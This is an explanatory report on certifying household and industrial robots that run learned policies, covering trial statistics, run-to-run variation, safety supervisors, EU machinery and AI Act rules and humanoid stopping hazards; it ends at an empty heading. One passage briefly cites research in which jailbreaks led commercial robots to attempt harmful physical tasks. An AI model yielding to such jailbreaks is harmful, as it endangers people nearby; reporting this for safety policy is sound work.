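# Certifying robots that learn: trials, staged approval and post-market monitoring

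## Approval before sale and monitoring after it: the basic terms

Certification is a formal decision that a product meets the requirements for sale or use. A public authority or an accredited testing body can make that decision, as can the maker where the law assigns it that duty. For most of the history of robotics, robots followed programs that engineers wrote and other engineers could read. Many newer robots instead run a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings into actions, and their behaviour can differ from one run to the next. Regulators therefore have to work out what evidence would justify letting such a robot near people, and what evidence should make them withdraw it.

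A robot that folds laundry makes a good test case. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one with wheels, three cameras and two seven-jointed arms, each with a gripper. Operators steered such robots through household chores for about 532 hours, and other people recorded roughly 1,000 hours of folding with hand-held grippers in more than 200 homes. The team trained a model, XR-2, on these recordings. One version folded clothes successfully in 58% of attempts, which rose to 93% after three more rounds of training on human corrections.

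That robot is a research machine, but similar products are close to market. In July 2026, Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders for an $8,000 home robot that folds laundry (Morgan, 2026, *Forget the LG CLOiD*). Start-ups have begun testing home humanoids, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wide adoption to take years.

If a maker wanted to sell the laundry robot, a regulator would learn rather little from the 93%, because a badly folded shirt hurts nobody. The regulator would need to know how often an arm closes on a hand or drags a hot iron off the table, in what sort of home, and with which version of the model. Such evidence is called pre-market evidence when it is gathered before a robot may be sold or used without special permission. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists what the release record should contain: hardware and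 software versions, the configuration of the policy, operating limits, the remaining risks, and anything left untested. The operating limits define the robot's operational domain, meaning the places, tasks, users and conditions for which it is approved.

Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence about a robot's performance in normal use and acting on that evidence. After a robot is sold, the main questions are whether it still behaves as it did in the tests, whether its owners use it as the maker assumed, and whether anyone hears about it when the robot nearly injures someone. *Embodied AI* (2025), a review of policy for robots that run on AI, finds existing frameworks for such monitoring unclear or short on detail, and leaves open whether users, the government or a private body should do it.

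### How a robot learns a policy

The laundry robot learned by imitation. A person steered the arms while the system recorded camera images and the person's actions thirty times a second. Training then adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output for a recorded moment was close to what the person did next. XR-2 has about five billion parameters, most of them weights. It takes in camera images, the state of the joints and a written instruction, and outputs the next fifty commands, which cover a little under two seconds of motion.

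The other main way robots learn is by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the robot tries different actions and improves its behaviour based on the outcomes, so a machine moving through a building can get better at avoiding obstacles it has met before. Engineers choose how outcomes are scored, but not which movements the robot uses to score well.

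Neither route produces a rule that an inspector could look up. A conventional robot's program may contain a line that halts the arm when someone steps on a pressure mat. A learned policy's code mostly multiplies and adds, and is the same whether the robot folds the shirt or drops it. Its five billion weights determine the behaviour, and nobody can check them one by one.

Makers can test a policy more cheaply without running the robot, by holding back some human demonstrations from training and measuring how far the policy's actions differ from them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared this error with the results of 930 real runs of a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Part of this mismatch arose because different policies were scored over different stretches of future motion.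 But two policies scored over the same stretch, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of their runs.

In most of the failed runs, the arm never moved. The operator had waited a median of 2.8 seconds before starting each demonstration, and some policies apparently learned to stay in the starting position. The held-back demonstrations could not reveal this, because the operator in them always started eventually. Scores on such demonstrations also mislead more generally, because on a real run each action changes what the cameras see next, so small errors can carry the arm into situations that no demonstration covered. Cowling's result comes from one task on one arm, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for a laundry robot. Held-back demonstrations would still miss many of that robot's possible failures, because recordings of people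 doing a job properly contain few of the ways a robot can get it wrong.

### Where the variation between runs comes from

Stochastic behaviour is behaviour that can differ between runs that start from the same observable situation. Some of it comes from the policy itself. XR-2, like many current models, produces its commands by starting from random noise and refining the noise, in five steps, into a plan of movement. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a software framework for robots, gives a useful way to write this down:

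a = f(z, ε)

Here z is everything the policy takes in, ε is a random draw, and f is a fixed function, so the same z and ε always give the same action a. A maker that logs the random draws along with the sensor readings can replay what the policy did, which is very useful after an accident.

Changing only the noise can improve a robot's performance. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, kept the weights of trained policies fixed and replaced the fresh random draws with a single constant one, chosen by search. Performance improved on 46 of 51 tasks, and the success rate on a real piston-assembly task rose by 28%. For certification, this means that a record of the weights does not fully specify the robot's behaviour, because the way it draws its random numbers is also part of the product.

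*VTouch++* (2026) proposes testing directly whether a policy is deterministic by feeding it the same observation many times and computing the variance of its output. On its scale, a variance below 0.001 counts as essentially deterministic, and one above 0.1 as a problem for most tasks. The test takes little effort and is worth having, but it covers only the policy.

The rest of the variation comes from the physical world, so a robot can behave stochastically even if its policy has no randomness. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) notes that in its trials on a real arm, sensor noise, inconsistent friction and contact, and motor delays made the outcome vary even when the commands were identical. The scene also changes between runs. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test programme on a bank of low-cost arms, lists changing room light, mistakes by the people who reset the objects, and objects, including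 an eye-drops carton, that wore down over the evaluation.

In an earlier study on the same arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested trained models twice on the same ten ball placements, for twelve pairs of tests. Of the 120 placements, 40 changed outcome between the first test and the second. If outcomes had been purely random at the same average success rates, about 44 would have changed. Of the 56 placements that succeeded the first time, 39 succeeded again, so the first result helped a little in predicting the second. The repeat tests covered policies that start from noise, so the study cannot separate variation caused by the policy's random draws from variation caused by the scene. An inspector who watches a single run also sees the combined effect of both.

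### Frozen, updated and continually learning policies

A frozen policy keeps the same weights for as long as the robot is in use. All copies are alike, so evidence from one robot counts for the others, but that evidence can become outdated. *Physical AI* points out that wear, new payloads, repaired parts and changed surroundings can each invalidate assumptions in the release record, even if the software stays the same.

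An updated policy is one that the maker retrains and sends out again. The corrections that took the laundry robot from 58% to 93% show why makers want to retrain. Several robots ran a shared policy, a human took over whenever it failed, and the system saved each correction as a new training example. But retraining produces a different model, which can lose skills that the old one had. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by mixing the corrections with an equal number of the original demonstrations.

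Even retraining a robot on identical data may not produce the same behavior. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, varying only the randomness in training. One model failed to start in 8 of 10 runs, while another never failed to start.

A continually learning policy changes in the owner's home, so each robot drifts away from the version the maker tested and from other robots of the same model. The Nori A3, a $1,688 home robot, may be an early example. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the robot as able to learn tasks and customisable by users. A product belongs in this category if teaching it a task changes the policy's weights rather than only storing a routine, a detail that advertising tends to omit.

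### The legal forms of approval

Laws differ on who decides whether a product complies, and when. Under **self-certification**, the maker declares that its product complies, and the authority checks afterwards. The United States regulates cars this way. According to its *OVSC Mission*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles. It buys some from dealers each year and has contractors test them against the federal standards.

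**Assessment by an outside body** means that an independent organisation checks a product before it goes on sale. Sometimes the maker chooses to pay for this. For example, the testing company UL Solutions advertises certification to UL 3300, a standard that covers service, education and entertainment robots, on its service page *Consumer and Commercial Robots*. In other cases the law requires outside assessment. In the EU, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For certain riskier machinery, it must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

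In **type approval**, a public authority certifies a type of product before sale, and the certificate covers every unit built to that type. European cars need it. Authorities used to base their decision mainly on tests of prototypes. According to VDA, the German car industry's association, newer rules also require member states to spot-check vehicles already approved.

**Device clearance and device approval** are two ways a medical device can reach the American market. The Food and Drug Administration clears a device if the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one legally on the market. It approves a high-risk device only if there is evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The da Vinci surgical robot reached American hospitals through clearance in 2000.

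In a **recall**, the maker repairs, replaces or takes back a product that has turned out to be dangerous after sale. Recall may be the main legal control on some home robots in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance page *Unregulated Products* covers consumer goods that have no standard or ban of their own. Their makers don't need the commission's approval before sale, but they must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Forcing a recall is slow because the commission generally has to hold a hearing first, so it usually tries to negotiate, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains.

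This last arrangement is hard to apply to learned policies. If a robot does something alarming once in many thousands of runs and the maker cannot reproduce it, it is hard to say when the 24 hours began. If the remedy is a retrained policy, the recall puts a new model into people's homes, and that model needs its own evidence.

### How conventional machine certification works

In the classical method, engineers list the hazards, add protective functions against them, and test those functions against fixed limits. For example, a factory arm that stacks boxes could crush someone who walks into its work area, so engineers put a curtain of light beams across the entrance and wire it to stop the arm when a person breaks a beam. This is a safety function, a part of the control system that is meant to prevent injury. Engineers assume by convention that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If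 the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain must therefore stand at least 0.8 metres from the danger zone, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. A tester measures the stopping time, and the installation passes if the curtain is far enough away.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the arm was doing when the person came in, so it would work equally well for an arm with a learned policy, provided people stay outside. But the laundry robot has to work where people live, sometimes with its grippers in the same basket as their hands. Limits on force and speed still help there, as do ordinary tests of wiring and pinch points, but they don't rule out the robot doing something harmful slowly and gently, such as setting a towel down on a lit stove.

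Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing robot safety frameworks suit deterministic machines in controlled settings. Their method needs a reasonably complete list of hazards, which is possible for a factory arm that only handles boxes. A household robot encounters whatever is lying about, and a grip that is harmless on an empty sleeve is dangerous when a child's arm is inside. The method also treats one test as evidence of how later runs will go, which Cowling's repeat tests show to be unsafe for at least some learned policies. It treats one specimen as representative of the whole type, which fails once robots learn separately. It also assumes that the product stays as it was on the day of the test, which is no longer true once the product is updated.

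Safety engineers are good at estimating how often a relay or a sensor fails, but a learned system can injure someone even when every part is working. It therefore doesn't fit a further, less obvious assumption, that danger comes mainly from something breaking. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planning software pulled the car over, which is normally the cautious thing to do, when it should have stayed where it was.

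Laboratories that test consumer products for safety currently examine things like materials and locking mechanisms, and *Embodied AI* calls it unrealistic to expect them to judge the safety of AI-driven robots.

### Rare and context-dependent failure

Careful testing can miss two kinds of failure, for different reasons. Rare failures happen so seldom that feasible testing will probably miss them. If the laundry robot makes a dangerous grab once in 100,000 runs, regardless of the home, a maker that performs 1,000 test runs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The maker can use that clean record to calculate a confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence, but this bound will be far above the true rate. Only more exposure, meaning more runs, hours or miles over which to count failures, will bring it down.

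A context-dependent failure is likely in some settings but unlikely in the ones that were tested. For example, the robot might make the same grab in half its runs, but only in dim rooms with a patterned carpet. Ten runs in such a room would almost certainly expose the failure, while a million runs in a bright laboratory would not.

Real policies behave like this. Cowling ran five trained models in light as bright as in the demonstrations and again in the room's dimmer everyday light. The arm started in 16 of 50 runs in the bright light and 2 of 50 in the dim light. Five models of another type showed no clear difference, so a tester could not have assumed that an effect found in one policy would appear in another. The laundry robot's developers saw a milder effect. A model that succeeded 85% of the time with varied garments and starting positions could exceed 95% in conditions like those of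 its training.

Averages blur the distinction. The overall failure rate r is the sum, over all settings, of how common each setting is (w) times how often the robot fails there (q):

r = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

If the dim room with the patterned carpet accounts for one run in 10,000 and the robot fails in half of them, these failures add one in 20,000 to r. They all fall on the few households with such a room, where the robot fails half the time. A regulator looking only at r could mistake this for a rare failure spread across all owners.

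## What the certificate covers: the machine, its safety functions or its learned behaviour

A certificate for the laundry robot could cover three things. The first is the physical machine (motors, wiring, edges, battery and balance). The second is the set of safety functions around the policy, such as the one that halts the arms when someone comes close. The third is the policy's behaviour, meaning what the robot picks up, where it puts things, and what it does when a child wanders in.

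Testing laboratories know how to examine a machine, and engineers have decades of practice with safety functions, but there is no agreed way to certify a learned policy. Makers and regulators therefore have good reason to favour designs in which the policy doesn't need a certificate, and EU law mostly relies on that approach. It is effective at preventing some kinds of injury but does nothing to prevent others.

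### How a supervisor can stand in for a certified policy

The usual design puts a second, much simpler controller between the policy and the motors. Engineers call it a supervisor or a safety filter. On the laundry robot it would work like this, many times a second:

1. The policy looks at the camera images and proposes a movement of the arms.
2. The supervisor reads its own sensors, which measure the speed of each joint, the force at the grippers and the distance to the nearest person.
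3. It calculates whether the proposed movement would stay within fixed limits on speed, force and distance.
4. If so, the movement goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the supervisor slows the arms or stops them.

In symbols, let a be the policy's proposed command, x the supervisor's measurements, and S(x) the set of commands that the limits allow in that situation. Then

command sent to the motors = a if a is in S(x), otherwise a slower command from S(x) or a stop

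The policy enters this rule only through a, and the result is within the limits for any value of a, whether the policy is well trained, badly trained or outputs random numbers. A regulator who has checked the limits, the sensors and the stop has therefore checked something true of every policy the maker could install.

The distance limit extends the light-curtain calculation to an arm that moves towards the person while the person moves towards it:

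d = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_a·t_r + b + m

Here v_p is the person's speed, t_r the time the supervisor takes to react, t_s the time the arm then needs to stop, v_a the arm's speed, b the distance the arm covers while braking, and m a margin for measurement error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the supervisor reacts in 0.1 seconds, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second stops in another 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 metres. The arm must then begin to stop when the person is 0.89 metres away, plus the margin. If the same arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the distance falls to about 0.31 metres, plus the margin. So the supervisor can let the arms move fast in an empty room and slow them down as someone approaches.

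A smoother version uses a control barrier function, which *Embodied AI* lists among the tools for formally verifying robot behaviour. Let h be the spare distance, meaning the gap between arm and person beyond the required minimum. The supervisor allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

With k set to 2 per second, the gap may close at no more than 1 metre per second when half a metre is spare, and 0.2 metres per second when 10 centimetres are spare. The spare distance can therefore approach zero but never reach it. If the policy's command would close the gap faster than this, the supervisor substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the condition. The guarantee fails if the sensors are wrong or if the person lunges faster than the arm can retreat.

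None of this helps when the robot's grippers and its owner's hands are in the same basket, because the distance between them is then zero by design. The supervisor has to limit speed and force instead. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. These limits also mean the robot takes a long time to fold a shirt.

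The argument holds only if the policy cannot change the limits, the supervisor is simple enough for an inspector to understand, and stopping is itself safe. The supervisor must also detect where people are, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in a home. A laser scanner near the floor will detect a pair of legs but not a hand under a towel. A maker may therefore want to use a trained network to recognise people in camera images, but then the supervisor would also contain a learned model, and the regulator could no longer set learned behaviour aside.

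### Harms that stay within the limits

A supervisor can act only on what it measures, so it must treat two scenes that produce the same measurements the same way, even if one is harmless and the other is not. A mug of cold water and a mug of freshly boiled tea weigh about the same, and the robot can carry both slowly and gently. It can also tip the tea over a toddler without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance from the arm.

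Other harms get through for the same reason. The robot may bring bleach when its owner wanted fabric softener, take one resident's pills to another, or bring scissors to a small child. *Embodied AI* gives a milder example, in which a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't predict that the glass will slide off and break.

A blocked exit is even more awkward. Suppose there is a fire, smoke confuses the cameras, and the supervisor stops the robot in a narrow hallway. The robot meets those limits because its speed and force are both zero, but nobody can get past it. The driverless taxi in San Francisco had a related problem, since a normally cautious manoeuvre caused the harm.

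Engineers can add ways for the supervisor to detect more hazards. A heat sensor would distinguish the tea from the water, and a map could mark doorways where the robot must never park. Such additions are well worth making for hazards that somebody has thought of, but they bring back the problem of listing everything that can go wrong in a home. The supervisor would probably also need another trained model for some distinctions, such as telling bleach from softener or a child from a short adult.

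How much this matters depends on the job. An arm that stacks boxes behind a fence is dangerous mainly because it could strike or crush someone, and a good supervisor deals with most of that danger. A supervisor deals with little of the danger from a robot that hands out medicine in a care home.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The main EU law on robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, makers follow a directive from 2006.

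The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) does not cover all robots. It excludes road vehicles that come under type approval, machines that a laboratory uses temporarily for research, and household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The recitals, which are the legislators' numbered reasons at the front of the adopted text, give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example of such an appliance. The regulation does not define a household appliance, so it is unclear whether a wheeled robot with two arms is one. If it is, the laundry robot could be exempt in a family home, while the same machine built for hotel laundries would have to comply.

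For robots covered by the regulation, a list in Annex I determines who checks them. Most machines are not on the list, and their makers assess conformity themselves. Makers of products in Part B of the list may do the same only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU has officially recognised as a way to comply, or equivalent EU specifications. These must cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body must be involved. Part B includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, so it covers many of the conventional parts an engineer would use to build a supervisor.

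A notified body must always assess products listed in Part A. The two machine-learning entries there cover safety components, and systems embedded in machinery, with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For embedded systems, outside assessment applies "in respect only of those systems". So if the laundry robot used a self-evolving model to detect hands and stop the arms, the notified body would have to examine that model but would not have to examine the folding policy.

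The regulation defines a safety function by its purpose, as a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A folding policy can cause an injury, as a saw blade can, but neither is a safety function because neither protects anyone.

| Part of the robot | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional person detector, sold separately | Part B | The maker, if it follows standards covering all requirements; otherwise a notified body |
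| Self-evolving model that triggers the stop | Part A | A notified body |
| Frozen model that triggers the stop | Disputed | A notified body, on the broad reading of "self-evolving" |
| Folding policy with no safety function, frozen or still learning | Not listed | The maker |

A frozen learned policy that performs no safety function thus doesn't need assessment by a notified body. More surprisingly, neither does a policy that keeps learning in the owner's home, as long as it also performs no safety function.

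Every machine in scope must meet the safety requirements in Annex III, even if it is exempt from outside assessment. One requirement is that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A policy that puts a towel on a lit stove would seem to breach it. Without outside assessment, the maker has to judge in advance whether its own robot complies, and an authority might not investigate until after a fire.

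Annex III also has special rules for self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act "beyond \[their\] defined task and movement space". Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the maker must ensure those records are kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time. As *Embodied AI* notes, this could mean either adjusting a robot's actions as it moves or sending out a new model later.

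A supervisor can enforce the movement-space part of the rule well, because software can check whether an arm has left a marked volume. The task limit is harder to enforce. If the maker defines the task as "fold laundry", a robot that drops a shirt on a heater is arguably still doing the task, only badly. A narrower definition would catch more of these failures, but the maker writes the definition.

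### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The disputed row in the table matters because most trained models in products are frozen. The regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour", so the phrase could cover only systems that go on learning after sale, or any system that got its behaviour from training. Frozen models are covered only on the broader reading.

Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, takes the broad view. It argues that the risks come from how trained systems work, whether or not they are still learning, and it would include a pre-trained network that detects anomalies in a factory. The broad reading would bring Intertek business, but the recitals partly support its argument. Legislators wanted outside assessment because of traits such as opacity and dependence on data, which a network still has after it stops learning.

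Other passages fit the narrow reading better. In the recitals, the European Union's legislators excluded software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn or evolve, but it is doubtful that it meets the second condition, since nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. The rules on risk assessment also refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, and a frozen model has no such evolution.

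The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports the narrow reading, but the reasons for the rule support the broad one. The maker of a person detector with a frozen model would still be wise to prepare for assessment by a notified body, because if the broad reading is correct, the product cannot lawfully be on the market without it.

The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation may settle the matter in practice, though it won't bind courts. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software vendor's page that follows the Commission's work, a group of experts endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. These cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the guide's editorial group had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions.

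### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU was bringing in the AI Act of 2024 alongside the Machinery Regulation. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some AI that serves as a safety component in a product. A learned person detector in a robot could have come under both laws.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, ended that overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product's own law. Only a few of the Act's provisions, including one on real-world testing, apply to products in Section B.

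The European Commission must instead write the requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

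The legislators made the change to simplify the rules. They wrote in the recitals that applying both laws to machinery might lead to overlaps, and that the sector's specific nature justified putting the requirements in its own law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that in practice a maker should benefit by not having to assess the AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards.

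Trade unions objected to removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, arguing that the change created uncertainty for little gain because the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. The omnibus's recitals lend this argument some support, since they list provisions that let makers fold AI checks into their existing risk and quality management.

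Ståhl and Romani also object to the arrangement for the period before the delegated acts arrive. Makers may use standards written for the AI Act, and the law will presume that a system meeting them also meets the AI-related requirements for machinery. They argue that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. This seems right, because following a good standard on training data gives a maker little legal protection if no article yet requires good training data, and nothing forces a careless competitor to follow the standard.

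The same omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would not have been subject to them before then anyway, which weakens their complaint about a two-year gap. The change matters mainly if the Commission is late. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to machinery automatically on that date, but now they apply only if the Commission has written them, and their strength depends on what it writes.

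Ståhl and Romani illustrate the danger with a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions is part of its special rules for self-evolving machines. "Self-evolving" is undefined, and if it doesn't cover a frozen model, the forklift's maker may have no duty under that rule to keep the record. The dispute over the term therefore affects both who inspects the brake and what investigators can learn after an accident.

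The omnibus also reworded the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which is wider than the one in the Machinery Regulation. It includes a component whose failure endangers health and safety, even if protecting people is not its purpose. A policy that can drag a hot iron off a table seems to fit. But an AI system in a product is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product also needs outside assessment under the law that covers it. The laundry robot would not need that assessment if its safety functions contained no machine learning, so its folding policy would probably stay outside the new requirements in 2028 as well.

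### Humanoids, where stopping can be the hazard

A supervisor needs a safe action to fall back on. For an arm bolted to the floor, that action is to brake and cut the power. It is nearly as simple for the laundry robot, which stands on wheels. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power.

The fall can do far more harm than the movement the stop prevented. If a 60-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 75 centimetres, it releases about 440 joules, roughly 220 times the energy of the arm moving at 1 metre per second in the earlier example.

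Several requirements in the European Union's Machinery Regulation are hard for a humanoid robot to satisfy together. Once a machine has come to a normal stop, its control system must cut the energy to the motors. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A power failure must not cause a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use. The regulation permits the motors to stay powered after a stop if this is necessary for operational reasons and the control system monitors and maintains the stopped state. A humanoid could therefore stand still under power, or crouch and then switch off. Neither would work if the battery died, so the robot would also need reserve power or joints that lock or give way slowly.

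Makers may also fall short of any requirement that the state of the art cannot yet meet, but they must come as close as possible to its objective. For a walking robot, this leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

Learned behaviour can also be part of a safety function. Suppose the maker trained the balance controller by trial and error in simulation, as many now do. When someone presses the emergency stop, that controller has to bring the robot safely to a crouch. It is then carrying out a protective measure whose failure would increase the risk, which meets the regulation's definition of a safety function. The robot might therefore need assessment by a notified body, depending again on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving. An inspector could hardly approve the stop without examining how the learned controller balances the robot.

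A maker could try to restore the division by adding a conventional balance controller as a backup. But if the learned policy leans the robot too far over a table, no controller can prevent the fall. The supervisor must therefore intervene before the robot leaves the set of positions and speeds from which the backup is known to work. Calculating that set requires a good model of the robot's body, its load and the floor, and a wet floor makes the set smaller.

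The simplest alternative is to keep people farther away than the robot can fall. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall needs at least that much clear space on every side, plus room for outstretched arms and forward motion. This can work in a fenced part of a warehouse, where a regulator could approve the robot much as it approves a conventional machine, but it rules out most of the jobs in homes and hospitals that humanoids are meant to do.

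### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

Standards bodies are further along with factory arms than with walking robots. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has a published 2025 edition. According to *Embodied AI*, it covers risk assessment and risk reduction, including safety and stopping functions. This approach essentially puts protection around the robot's task and certifies that protection.

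For humanoids, the most relevant document is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. As of September 2026 it had not been published and had no announced date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a short summary of a guide prepared for Robot Magazine. None of the five ISO documents on humanoids and legged robots examined in the guide had been published. One of them, a new edition of the service robot standard ISO 13482, was in its final stage of approval. *Embodied AI* had cited a 2025 edition of that standard as if it already existed.

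From January 2027, European law will require a walking factory robot to be safe, but no harmonised standard will fully describe how to show that it is. Le Fil Robotique adds that the relevant standards depend on use, so the same humanoid may need to meet different ones on a production line and in a hotel lobby.

China has moved faster in approving standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a trade press article, reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation approved six national standards under its Announcement No. 43 of 2026. They take effect on 1 April 2027 and cover general rules, perception of the environment, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing in simulation.

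Several of these subjects concern what the robot perceives and decides, which ISO 10218 largely leaves to the maker. But the perception standard is a recommended one, and Gasgoo says it aims to harmonise technical requirements and make products easier to compare. A robot could score well on perception and still hand the scissors to the child. A broader plan from August 2026 gives safety a clearer place. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the industry ministry's draft guideline, which calls for at least 100 standards by 2028 and includes safety governance as one of several areas. The ministry took public comments on the draft until 23 September 2026.

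### Proposals to certify the model as well

To fill this gap, *Embodied AI* proposes that national authorities require robots that run on AI to pass safety evaluations before public use. The certification would cover both the model and its application in a particular robot. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data, safety benchmark results, intended operating environments and safety measures. Governments could then legally restrict the robot to the environments on its card and audit makers' claims.

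The proposal leaves open who would do the testing. It could be a national laboratory within an existing AI safety institute, or private companies. Requirements would vary with risk, so a toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine. As a stricter option, governments could allow only robots with a quantitative proof of safety.

The best argument for this is that a supervisor cannot detect some harms. A tester could show a model hundreds of scenes with hot drinks, medicines, children and doorways, and check what it proposes to do, without putting anyone at risk. The test could also cover deliberate misuse. *Embodied AI* cites research in which attackers used "jailbreaks", inputs that bypass a model's safety training, to make commercially available robots attempt harmful physical tasks. A supervisor would not stop many of those tasks if the robot did them slowly. Since several makers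 may build on the same underlying model, one examination could find a weakness that all their robots share.

Certifying a shared model also raises serious difficulties, because its behaviour depends on the robot that runs it. The same weights may carry a mug safely with one gripper and drop it with another, and even the way a robot draws its random numbers can change how often it succeeds. *Embodied AI* addresses part of this problem by proposing that certification cover the gap between simulation and reality and the match between hardware and software. In practice, the certificate would have to name the robot, the gripper and the software version, which would lose much of the saving from examining a shared model only once.

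The other difficulty is that few suitable benchmarks exist, as *Embodied AI* acknowledges. Even a model that proposes the right action for every picture it is shown can spill the tea when it has to carry the mug. For now, an authority certifying a robot's learned behaviour would have to rely largely on trials of the complete robot.

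## What a set of trials shows about a learned robot

The simplest trial of a complete robot is a set of repeated runs that each end in a pass or a fail. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, ran such a trial on a surgical robot with a policy trained by imitation. The robot attempted part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders that were ex vivo (outside the animal's body) and not in its training data. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

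The paper reports a 100% success rate, which is correct for those eight organs. But a hospital would care about the next few hundred operations, and eight successes are too few to predict those with much confidence. A robot that fails in one operation in ten still has a 43% chance of completing eight in a row.

### The bound from a record without failures

Suppose the robot fails with probability p on every run. It then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

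(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 8, p is 0.312, so a robot that succeeds in all eight trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 31%, at one-sided 95% confidence. "One-sided" means that the 5% covers only the risk that the true rate is above that limit.

For longer trials, p is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The approximation is cautious because it overestimates p, by a large amount for very short trials.

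If k runs fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. A single failure raises it considerably:

| Runs | Bound with no failures | Shortcut, 3/n | Bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.6% |

A maker needs 59 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5%, and 299 to show one below 1%.

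The 31% figure from the gallbladder trial is an upper bound on the robot's failure rate, not a best guess. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally plausible beforehand, eight successes would lower the expected rate to 10%. But few people would start from that assumption, and a regulator who used a more optimistic one would have to defend it. The upper bound avoids this problem because it requires no starting assumption about which failure rates are plausible.

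### Steps and self-corrections in the gallbladder trial

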